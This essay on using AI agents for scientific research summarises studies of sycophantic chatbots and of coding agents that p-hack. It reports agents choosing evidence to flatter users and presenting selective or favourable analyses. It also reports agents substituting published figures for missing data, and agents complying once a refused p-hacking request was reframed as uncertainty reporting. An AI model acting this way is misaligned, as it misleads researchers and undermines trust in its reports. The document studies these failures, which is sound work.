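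By March, Schwartz was using language models for all his research. He typically had four or five projects running at once and moved between windows to check results and send new prompts. He says he was trying ambitious problems and most of them failed. When people asked why he wasn't publishing a paper every two weeks, he replied that he saw no reason to. He still decided which results deserved a paper. He says he can usually tell quickly whether an idea is promising, but he doesn't give a rule for when to stop or say how many projects he dropped. Readers can't tell from his account whether some of them were good ideas that Claude carried out badly.

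### Four hundred candidate problems

That summer, Schwartz stopped trying to make Claude work like a student. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a search for problems that suit current models' strengths, especially connecting methods from distant fields. He and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations, and he set stricter terms for using it. According to *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), a person sets the targets and standards, and ordinary programs compute every number, so that "no result rests on the model's judgment".

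According to DeepTech深科技's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, the team counts one type of particle-physics problem as solved only when it has the complete formula and a short program that can evaluate the formula to any precision on an ordinary laptop. Anyone can then compare the digits with a separate calculation of the original quantity. This makes it much harder for a model to pass off a wrong result than when a curve only has to look right.

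According to the same report, Schwartz and 19 collaborators started with about 400 candidate problems and had 36 manuscripts in 18 fields after three months. So about nine in ten candidates had not become manuscripts, though not all of them were necessarily bad ideas. Zinner (2026) adds in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that the 36 were still being explored and verified in October.

A correct answer could still be uninteresting. In one project, Claude solved an equation used to test whether chance alone explains the changing mix of trees in a forest. On an island in Panama, the mix changed 4.5 times faster than chance alone would allow. Schwartz was excited, but the ecologist James O'Dwyer told him that many ecologists would be unimpressed, because they already knew that chance didn't explain everything. O'Dwyer suggested subtracting the effect of chance and studying what remained, and they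 built a new model on that basis.

A genetics project followed the same pattern. Claude solved an old equation about rare mutations and applied it to data from about 730,000 people. Schwartz wrote to three biologists because he couldn't judge the result, and eventually brought in his Harvard colleague Michael Desai. Desai admired the mathematics but thought the original question had limited value, and proposed studying pairs of neighbouring mutations. The team analysed 5.7 billion pairs and found that gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one, could explain about 95% of the departure from the standard model.

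In both cases the expert dropped the question and kept the method, which is a form of backtracking. The digits were right, so checking them could not have prompted this decision. The expert had to know what other scientists in the field already believed and what they still wanted to find out. Schwartz could make that judgement in physics, where Claude's claims of a fantastic result were often wrong, but not in ecology or genetics. He also learned when to let a long calculation continue and when to demand a better method, because Claude's estimates of how long it would take were unreliable.

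### What newer models have changed

Claude Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and its error rate is a poor guide to current models. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues built from 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them from a single prompt. When the team showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the human solutions. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, and each correct answer cost less than $3 on average.

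Andreas Karch, who had written one of the wrong answers, now uses the model to check his own work. He sends it one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. Schwartz, by contrast, had to check every step of Claude's work. The argument that only an expert can catch the errors in well-defined calculations is now much weaker.

Models have also solved problems whose answers were not already known. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) recounts how Claude met a challenge he had issued about a month earlier, to extend a calculation in a simplified particle theory to a new level of precision. On his blog, he puts the cost at roughly $1,000 and explains that the problem had a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. (Anthropic paid him for his time.) In November, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the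 physics of black holes* (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had produced two further results.

These results show that models can now finish far harder calculations than the one Schwartz supervised, but not whether a model would abandon a calculation that was leading nowhere. Raju told Kagan-Kans that he would not make a second version of his test. Physicists had already given him the hardest problems they could, and open research questions have no answer key.

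## What flattering feedback does to a person testing a hypothesis

A researcher without an answer key has to judge an idea by the results she sees. An agent often determines which results she sees, because it chooses what to run and what to report. If its choices favour her idea, she can reason carefully and still become sure of something false. Researchers have studied this effect in people, using a number puzzle and faulty machine-learning code.

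### A hidden rule about three numbers

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. People tended to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and then propose triples like 8-10-12 that fitted the guess. Every "yes" seemed to confirm it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) recounts that only six people announced the right rule at the first attempt. Those six had tried an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

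Batista and Griffiths (2026) let a chatbot choose the triples in a new version of the puzzle, described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They recruited 557 people online, of whom 504 gave a final answer. This time the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Each participant saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated the guess from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then showed a second triple and later a third, and the participant guessed and rated again after each one. Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot.

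| Chatbot | How it chose the next triples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but break the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction about triples | 5.9% |

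People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Nobody had told the default chatbot to flatter, yet its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was confirming their guesses on purpose. (Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, but they would have said so for differences of up to about 12 points, which is generous when both rates are below 10%.)

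Confidence moved the other way. It rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points when the triples didn't fit the person's guess and by 56.8 when they were random. Most people in the random group never found the rule, but they learned that their guess was probably wrong, which is more useful than the rule itself to someone deciding whether to drop an idea.

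The praise itself seems to have done little harm, since users of the agreeable chatbot found the rule no less often than users of the default one. The choice of examples mattered more. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a related result from experiments with 2,405 people. Chatbots that took the user's side in a personal conflict made the user less willing to apologise, and a neutral tone did not change this effect.

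Oddly, random triples worked better than triples chosen to break the guess, possibly because a triple chosen to break one guess can still fit a similar one. The paper's example, 2-8-14, breaks "increases by 2" but still goes up in equal steps. A random set of even numbers would usually break both. The difference between the disconfirming and confirming chatbots, 14.1% against 8.4%, could also be due to chance.

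The random group had the most dropouts. About 16% of its members gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. If the same share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, its discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default rate.

### How correct reasoning leads to a wrong answer

Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly logical person would make the same mistake if she misunderstood how the chatbot picked its examples, so the participants need not have been gullible, or even biased towards their own guesses.

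Suppose only two rules are possible. The narrow rule allows 10 triples, and the wide rule allows those 10 plus 90 others. If an example is drawn at random from the triples that the true rule allows, each of the 10 shared triples has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the wide rule. An example that fits both rules therefore favours the narrow one by ten to one.

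Suppose the wide rule is true, and she starts out thinking it ten times as likely as the narrow one. The first triple fits both, which brings her to even odds. She tells the chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it shows her another triple that fits that rule. The odds are now ten to one for the narrow rule. After one more such triple, the odds are a hundred to one, and she is 99% sure of the wrong answer.

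Her arithmetic is right, but the chatbot picked the last two triples to match what she had said, so it would have shown her triples from the same ten whichever rule was true. Those two triples are no evidence for her guess, and she should still give it a 50% chance. Random examples would have corrected her quickly, because ninety of the wide rule's hundred triples break the narrow rule, and any one of those would disprove it. Two random triples would both have fitted her guess only 1% of the time.

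The paper also proves that, on average, such a chatbot brings a group of people no closer to the truth. Suppose many people consider the narrow and wide rules equally likely, and half name each one. Each person then sees one triple that fits the rule they named. Everyone who named the narrow rule becomes 91% sure of it. Of those who named the wide rule, one in ten happens to see a triple that the narrow rule also allows, and becomes 91% sure of the narrow rule too. The rest see a triple that rules it out. So 55% of the group are now 91% sure of the narrow rule and 45% have rejected it. Almost everyone has become surer, but the group's average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%.

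The soil scientist's misleading score of 91% came about in much the same way. A program that only recognised farms would have passed his agent's test as easily as one that had learned what low-carbon soil looks like, so the score gave him little reason to believe one explanation over the other.

### Misled by true results

An agent that runs code usually returns real results. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user to test whether real results are enough to protect a researcher. The user starts undecided about a yes-or-no question and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she states a view, and the chatbot mentions one of two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a sycophantic one picks whichever better supports the view she just stated.

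When the chatbot always flattered the user and could invent evidence, the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer in half of the conversations. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence made this less common but didn't prevent it. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened detectably more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the problem without eliminating it. A warned user was misled more often by selectively presented facts than by invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

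The simulation can't show how often real people are misled, because its designers chose the numbers. It does show that, besides checking each reported result, a researcher needs to know which results the agent left out.

### Students repairing machine-learning programs

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task much closer to research. The researchers gave two machine-learning programs that performed badly to 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. One program predicted who had a high income, and the other predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each. In the income program, for example, one group outnumbered the other by ten to one in the data, and the code did not correct for it.

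Each student worked on both programs, one with each of two chatbots, and the researchers balanced the order. Before using the chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to start from those guesses. The students then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and began with a hidden step that used the list of planted mistakes to identify misconceptions in the student's question. One chatbot had no further instructions and usually corrected the misconception, while the other had instructions to agree with the student.

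The researchers scored the repaired programs on fresh data with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On average, the students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the flattering one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made the program worse.

The students spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice when they used the flattering chatbot, compared with 3% when they used the corrective one. They did not trust the flattering chatbot more, and they put mistaken ideas to both chatbots and acted on the advice about equally often. One student asked about a problem that the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several rounds trying to get that code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said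 afterwards.

That student might well have felt productive, because every round dealt with a real error message. An agent can go through the same cycle on its own in minutes, and the user may see only the finished code.

When the researchers asked the 24 students to compare the two chatbots, only seven described anything like sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference, and five mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone. The students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they said the corrective one gave them more alternative ideas. One student who did worse with the flattering chatbot blamed their own questions.

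### Would an expert do better?

An expert would know more than the students and would start from better guesses. Suppose she begins the puzzle thinking the wide rule is 10,000 times as likely as the narrow one. After three fitting triples, she is only 9% sure of the narrow rule, but two more make her 91% sure. Her knowledge delays the mistake, but she avoids it only if she realises how the chatbot is choosing the examples.

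She could also run her own tests, which the Princeton participants could not. They spent about five minutes on a game with nothing at stake, and the chatbot supplied every triple. The students could run their programs and see several scores after each change. They still went wrong, perhaps because nobody had told them which score mattered. When one group outnumbers the other ten to one, a program that always predicts the larger group is useless, even though it is right 91% of the time. An experienced machine-learning researcher would probably notice that.

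The gap between 49% and 5% also overstates what a researcher could gain from a less sycophantic agent. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their two chatbots may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. The corrective chatbot also depended on a list of the planted mistakes. Nobody has such a list in exploratory research, so an agent that disagrees with the researcher may itself be wrong.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which novices tended to rely on AI advice too much and experts too little. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An experienced researcher might likewise dismiss an agent's sound objection to her favourite idea. One of the students also dismissed a correct warning, insisting that the program's problem was something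 else.

Talking to a sycophantic model does not always push people further into their own views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested chatbot advice on 30 tasks and found that it made people's choices more alike on average. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted otherwise. The harm in the two experiments arose when people stated a wrong hypothesis and the chatbot built on it. Those conditions are common when a researcher asks an agent for a prototype. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated expectation can also shape an agent's data analysis.

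### Asking the model to be critical

The obvious remedy is to ask the model for criticism, and some of the students already did this in their own work. One had changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to put honesty before validation, but said it didn't work. Others asked for alternatives or for an idea's downsides, or kept asking "are you sure?"

Controlled tests of the model's answers are more encouraging. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason. They then repeatedly challenged its answers to a set of factual questions. Its final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 60% without the instruction. Its general knowledge was about the same in both cases, so the gain came from resisting pressure.

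The instruction worked less well on feedback about a piece of work, which is closer to what a researcher asks for. When users said they really liked an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties. The figure was still 65% with the instruction; 50% would mean the remark had no effect.

Naveed and Fain also tested whether people benefited. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model. Those who had the accuracy-first version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. In the other, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails, and the final drafts did not differ detectably in quality. Emails are easy to revise, so the second result may not hold for research. But a researcher who finds the accuracy-first version unpleasant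 may stop using it before it helps her.

The wording of a request also affects how sycophantic the answer is. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared questions with statements that made the same claim. They report that three models gave almost no sycophantic answers to questions and far more to statements, especially ones that began "I am convinced". Telling the model to turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The prompts covered debatable everyday topics, and the models are now old.

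A question that reveals the user's preference works less well than a neutral one. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices such as what to name a cat. Many newer models had become less likely to agree when a question ended in "right?" But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points across all models, compared with the plain question. The more tentative "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" also drew more agreement than the same sentence with "right?" in nearly every model. The models answered only yes or no, so they might do better with room to explain.

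Room to explain also seems to matter when users challenge an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model can reason in full before it replies, a challenge corrects more answers than it spoils. When the model has to reply briefly, it's hard to tell which effect is larger. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore more reasonable than the students' experience suggests, although Schwartz found that Claude's answers could drift towards what he seemed to want if he kept pressing.

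### When criticism becomes stubbornness

A model can also avoid sycophancy by never changing its answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed an answer when a user, or a source described as reliable, suggested a different one. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78%), but it also followed the reliable source much less often (27% versus 98%).

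Prompts against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They made models less likely to adopt the user's suggestions, but also less likely to adopt those from reliable sources, such as experts, textbooks and the output of software tools. The two drops were closely correlated. This is a serious problem for a research agent, because it learns from the output of the programs it runs. If the beekeeping researcher tells it that the recordings are matched to the wrong hives, she needs it to check and correct the matching, however critical she has asked it to be.

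More specific instructions may avoid some of this. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven models play Wason's game themselves (three are counted twice, once with written reasoning and once without). Like people, the models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to choose a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other was to work out two rules at once, the hidden rule and its reverse. Among the models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among those that didn't, looking for opposites helped, but the two-rule instruction lowered the average from 19% to 13%.

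Both instructions tell the model what to test next, without asking it to be harsh or to disagree, and the result can change its conclusion. The researcher could test her idea about the beehives the same way, by asking for the recordings in which the hum changed but the colony stayed.

The Princeton results suggest an even simpler approach, keeping the guess away from whatever chooses the examples. The researcher can have an ordinary program draw the test recordings at random, and she can ask the agent whether the hum changes before swarming without saying she believes it does. Random examples can miss rare exceptions, though, so someone has to look for those deliberately. If the narrow rule in the puzzle had covered 90 of the wide rule's 100 triples, two random triples would both have fitted the narrow rule 81% of the time.

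## Data analysis when the user wants a positive result

Drawing the test cases at random still leaves the agent free to choose how to analyse them. Suppose an education researcher suspects that a later school bus improves attendance and gives an agent the records of a district that changed its timetable. The agent can count absences or late arrivals, look at all pupils or one of four year groups, and include or leave out a week of snow closures. These choices produce 20 versions of the analysis, and a careful analyst could defend any of them.

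If the agent tries several ways of analysing the data and reports only the most favourable result, it is doing a specification search, which researchers often call p-hacking when the goal is a low p-value. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower.

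### Twenty tries at one idea

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas like the one about the bus are right. A single planned test detects a real effect 80% of the time (its power) and gives a false positive 5% of the time. So 80 of the right ideas pass, along with 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An idea that passes has a 64% chance (80 in 125) of being right, compared with 10% before the test.

If the agent instead tries 20 independent versions of each analysis and reports any success, each wrong idea has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing. This is the same chance that the laboratory with twenty worthless ideas had of seeing at least one pass. (The match with the 64% in the last paragraph is a coincidence.) About 577 wrong ideas pass, along with nearly all of the 100 right ones. An idea that passes therefore has only about a 15% chance of being right, so the researcher has learned very little from the search.

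The researcher can repair most of the damage by testing the version that succeeded once more, unchanged, on data that played no part in the search. About 29 of the 577 wrong ideas pass again, and so do 80 of the 100 right ones, which raises the chance that a passing idea is right to about 73%. But she would wrongly drop the other 20 right ideas. If she can only spare a small fresh sample, which gives the test a power of 50%, she would drop half of the right ideas, and the chance would be about 63%.

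The 20 versions of the bus analysis are not independent, because they use many of the same pupils. The table shows how correlation between versions changes the result, assuming that the test statistics are normally distributed and that every pair is equally correlated.

| Correlation between the 20 versions | A wrong idea passes at least once | Chance that an idea is right if it passes | Chance after one fresh confirming test |
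|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 43% | 92% |
| 1 (the same test 20 times) | 5% | 64% | 97% |

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, distinguishes slow p-hacking, in which the p-value changes only a little from one analysis to the next, from fast p-hacking, in which it changes a lot. Leaving out the snow week would probably be slow, while switching from absences to late arrivals could be fast. Each attempt in a slow search does less harm, but an agent can make many attempts. Agreement among correlated versions of an analysis is also weaker evidence than it looks, as it was among the three models that checked Schwartz's physics.

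### Which requests lead to a search

Agents do not always search for a positive result when a user wants one. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, gave two coding agents the data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They wrote eight prompts by combining two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran each combination of agent, paper and prompt ten times, for a total of 640 sessions.

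According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked outright for significant results, they refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But they complied when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, and worked systematically through alternative analyses. The estimates then grew most where the study design left the most choices open.

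This wording probably works because trying alternative analyses is good practice. A specification search runs the same 20 versions as an honest account of uncertainty, but gives the education researcher only the most favourable result instead of all 20. The code may be identical, so an agent that screens requests for bad intentions will have trouble distinguishing the two.

Newer agents take less prompting to produce a positive result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single planned test would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. Someone who picked the best of 15 independent tests would get a significant result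 54% of the time, and picking the best of 41 would raise that to 88%. The agents could choose what to test as well as how to test it, so the rates would probably be lower for one fixed hypothesis.

Some of the agents noticed the problem and tried to correct for having run several tests, but this did not make the results reliable. Suppose an agent looks at charts of 20 outcomes, formally tests the three that look most promising, and requires a p-value below 0.05 divided by three. That would be the right correction if it had chosen the three in advance. But it will still report a false positive about 29% of the time, because the correction doesn't account for the 17 outcomes that the agent ruled out by eye.

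The same thing happens in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff with A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Ordinary programs compute every number in the agent's formal reports, which prevents invented figures, but the model chooses which procedures to run, so the selection of figures can still be biased. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking to experimenters who wanted positive results, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings.

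One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In a four-week test of a change that does nothing, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the four separate weeks will be significant, if the weeks are independent. Checking every overlapping seven-day period raises that chance further. Another user named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Removing that date might be justified if the servers had failed that day, but the user should have checked for a failure before knowing how removal would affect the result.

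Meta's team doesn't say how often this happened. It now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. It still lets the agent explore. In one case, the agent found in ten minutes that a strange metric was counting some activity twice, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. The team allows any search when debugging, but says a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the experimenter fixed beforehand.

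A user can also search for a positive result by running several sessions, even if no agent searches for one itself. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock market data. The agents differed substantially in their choice of measures, such as whether to count trading volume in dollars or in shares. A researcher who dislikes the first answer can therefore start a new session and may get a different answer. Each session's record would show an agent that picked one reasonable method and reported it honestly, so only someone who knew about the discarded sessions would see the search.

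### The same estimates with a different verdict

Even sound results can lead to a biased conclusion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026; also listed as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*) separates the analysis from the verdict. The analysis includes the choice of data, measures and statistical methods, and produces estimates. The verdict turns those estimates into an answer, ideally by a rule such as "the hypothesis has support if at least four of the six estimates are negative and significant".

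The test question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 human teams answered it using the same international survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The new study ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each. In every run, the agent had to write a plan before analysing anything, carry it out, and then choose a verdict.

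Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support changed some of their methods but not their average estimates. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. By contrast, human teams that favoured tougher immigration policy had found slightly more negative effects than neutral teams.

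Explicitly asking the agents to explore other defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis" had a much larger effect on Claude Code.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significant in the predicted direction | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary prompt | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory prompt | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
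| Codex, ordinary prompt | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory prompt | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The small rise in Claude Code's estimates could be due to chance, but its verdict flipped in most runs. A typical run under the ordinary prompt produced about 53 estimates, of which roughly ten supported the hypothesis. Those were enough for an agent to argue for the hypothesis without distorting any of the regressions. Someone who checked only the code and the estimates would have found almost nothing wrong.

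Claude Code was following an instruction here, so the result doesn't show that it would slant a conclusion unasked. The evidence also comes from only one research question, and the instruction hardly affected Codex. Still, the instruction resembles requests that researchers make in good faith, such as asking for the analysis that shows an effect most clearly.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip mostly to plans that had no rule for reaching a verdict. Claude Code stated such a rule in 11 of 20 plans under the ordinary prompt, but in only 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. Of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, at least 10 concluded in favour. In three runs the agent loosened its standards instead, and in one of these it counted a p-value of 0.10 as support.

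However, their figures suggest that a written rule was not enough. Since 18 confirmatory runs concluded in favour and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have concluded in favour. Under the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. This may be partly because the agent wrote the rules after reading the confirmatory prompt, so it could make them easy to satisfy. It also seldom quoted a rule from the plan in its conclusions, doing so in only 2 of the 20 confirmatory runs, compared with 10 runs under the ordinary prompt. A rule is therefore much safer if the researcher writes it and a separate program, or a colleague who hasn't been told what result she wants, applies it.

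People need this discipline too. Across the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

### When the agent can see the expected answer

The result a user wants can come from a published paper as well as from the user's own opinion. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks drawn from 54 papers. In each task, an agent is asked to run a study's original code on its original data and report a particular result. In ten tasks, the necessary data are missing, and the right answer is to say so. These ten resemble a research idea that the available evidence can't settle.

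The study ran every task three times with each of two agents, Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex). It then also gave the agents the published paper, and finally added a confirmatory prompt. This prompt began by stressing the importance of reporting uncertainty, as did the wording that had worked on Asher's agents. It then asked for alternative defensible approaches and the results closest to the published ones.

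| Correct answers on the ten impossible tasks | Data and code only | With the published paper | With the paper and the confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The paper presents Claude Code's 70% as a decline from 100%, but between those two conditions the agent received both the published paper and a confirmatory prompt. Seeing the expected number in the published paper was enough to lower its score to 63.3%, and there is no sign that adding the prompt made it worse. Codex did get worse with the prompt, falling from 27 right answers out of 30 to 18. With only ten tasks, these differences are rough. In the wrong answers, the agents used figures from the published paper instead of reporting that the data were missing.

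The same prompt seemed to help Codex across the benchmark's 221 tasks. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% with the paper alone to 74.1%, and the share of tasks it failed to answer fell from 12.2% to 0.5%. The pressure to match the published result apparently made it keep working through software errors that had stopped it before. That persistence is useful when the code is broken and the result exists, but it produces a false result when there is none to find.

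A researcher testing a new idea may have stated her expected result in a grant proposal or draft abstract. If those files are in the agent's folder, she should remove them before the test so that the agent doesn't see the prediction.

### When the user asks for harsh criticism

Someone who distrusts an agent's enthusiasm might ask it to be merciless. Balani and Panda tested this with summaries of four invented studies. The first found a real effect, and the second found an apparent effect that was due to the length of the responses. The third was large enough to rule out a meaningful effect, and the fourth was too small to tell. The model wrote 30 reports for each combination of a summary and one of four instructions, 480 in total. A second language model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each report drew the wrong conclusion.

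With a neutral instruction, only one report in 120 did. When the instruction was to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, the model dismissed the real effect in 29 of 30 reports. It made no false claims about the numbers, but dwelt on doubts about things like sample size until the finding seemed untrustworthy. A researcher who relied on such a report would wrongly drop a good idea.

When the user asked for signs of significance, the model rarely invented a positive finding. But one study was too small to show whether there was an effect, and all 30 reports on it drew the wrong conclusion. Most called it credible evidence of no effect, which gave the user an unjustified reason to give up on the idea.

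The spurious effect did not mislead the model under any of the four instructions. This may be only limited reassurance, because the summary explicitly marked that result as having failed a check, and a model working with raw data would have to think of the check first. A human reviewer might also find some of the critical doubts about the real effect reasonable, though the judging model counted them as errors. Even so, the neutral instruction worked best, and an instruction to be completely honest worked nearly as well, with four errors in 120. A researcher who wants a sound verdict should probably avoid asking the model to praise or attack the result.

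### Writing the verdict before the result

A stopping rule therefore needs to specify more than "drop the idea if the result isn't significant". For the bus study, the researcher needs to choose one measure (absences) and one group (all pupils), decide how to handle the snow week, and say what each possible result would mean. She might decide that the change is worth pursuing only if it reduces absence by at least half a day per pupil each term. The analysis will give an estimate and a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

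She could then keep the idea if the estimate is at least half a day and the whole interval is above zero, and drop it if the whole interval is below half a day. Otherwise she would record it as untested. If the estimate is a saving of 0.3 days and the interval runs from a loss of 0.4 to a saving of 1.0, the study has not shown whether the bus helps. Recording the idea as untested keeps an agent from presenting a weak test as a failure, as Balani and Panda's model did. The agent can still run the other 19 versions for her to learn from, but they do not change the verdict.

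Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers who experiment on agents should adopt it, because extra runs cost so little that specification search can become routine and largely invisible. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) address studies in which a language model labels or generates the data. In such studies, a researcher can adjust the model's prompts and settings until the desired result appears. As the title suggests, they propose committing to an analysis that uses a model that does not exist yet, so nobody can have tuned the prompts to it.

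If the idea came out of a search, the researcher still needs to confirm it with a fresh test, and she should expect a weaker result. *When Samples Shape Significance* (Ale, Islam and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated findings from 24 papers in top economics journals, using 40 new random samples for each. The t-statistics, which divide an estimate by a measure of its uncertainty, shrank by 31%. The usual threshold for significance is about 2, so a t-statistic of 2.5 would shrink to about 1.7 and miss it. A confirming sample the same size as the original may therefore be too small, and a result that isn't significant in that sample would not by itself be a good reason to drop the idea.

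When no fresh data exist, as in a study of a past reform, a researcher can still rerun the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to correct a p-value after the analysis is finished. They reset the agent, give it the same prompt with many random subsamples of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then compare this overall rate with the rate when that analysis looks favourable. The ratio of the two, which they call λ, measures how much the choice depends on the result.

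Suppose the agent reports that a higher minimum wage affected teenagers' employment, with a p-value of 0.03. In the replays, it focuses on teenagers 30% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the result for teenagers is at least that strong, so λ is 3. If there were no effect, a p-value this low would occur in 3% of all datasets, but in 9% of those where the agent chose to report on teenagers. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.09, and the result is no longer significant. An agent that always chose teenagers would have a λ of 1 and need no correction.

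In simulations, this method brought the rate of false positives down to near 5%. It also revealed selection that the agents did not report. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. The method needs many repeated runs, and it assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and chooses in a stable way.

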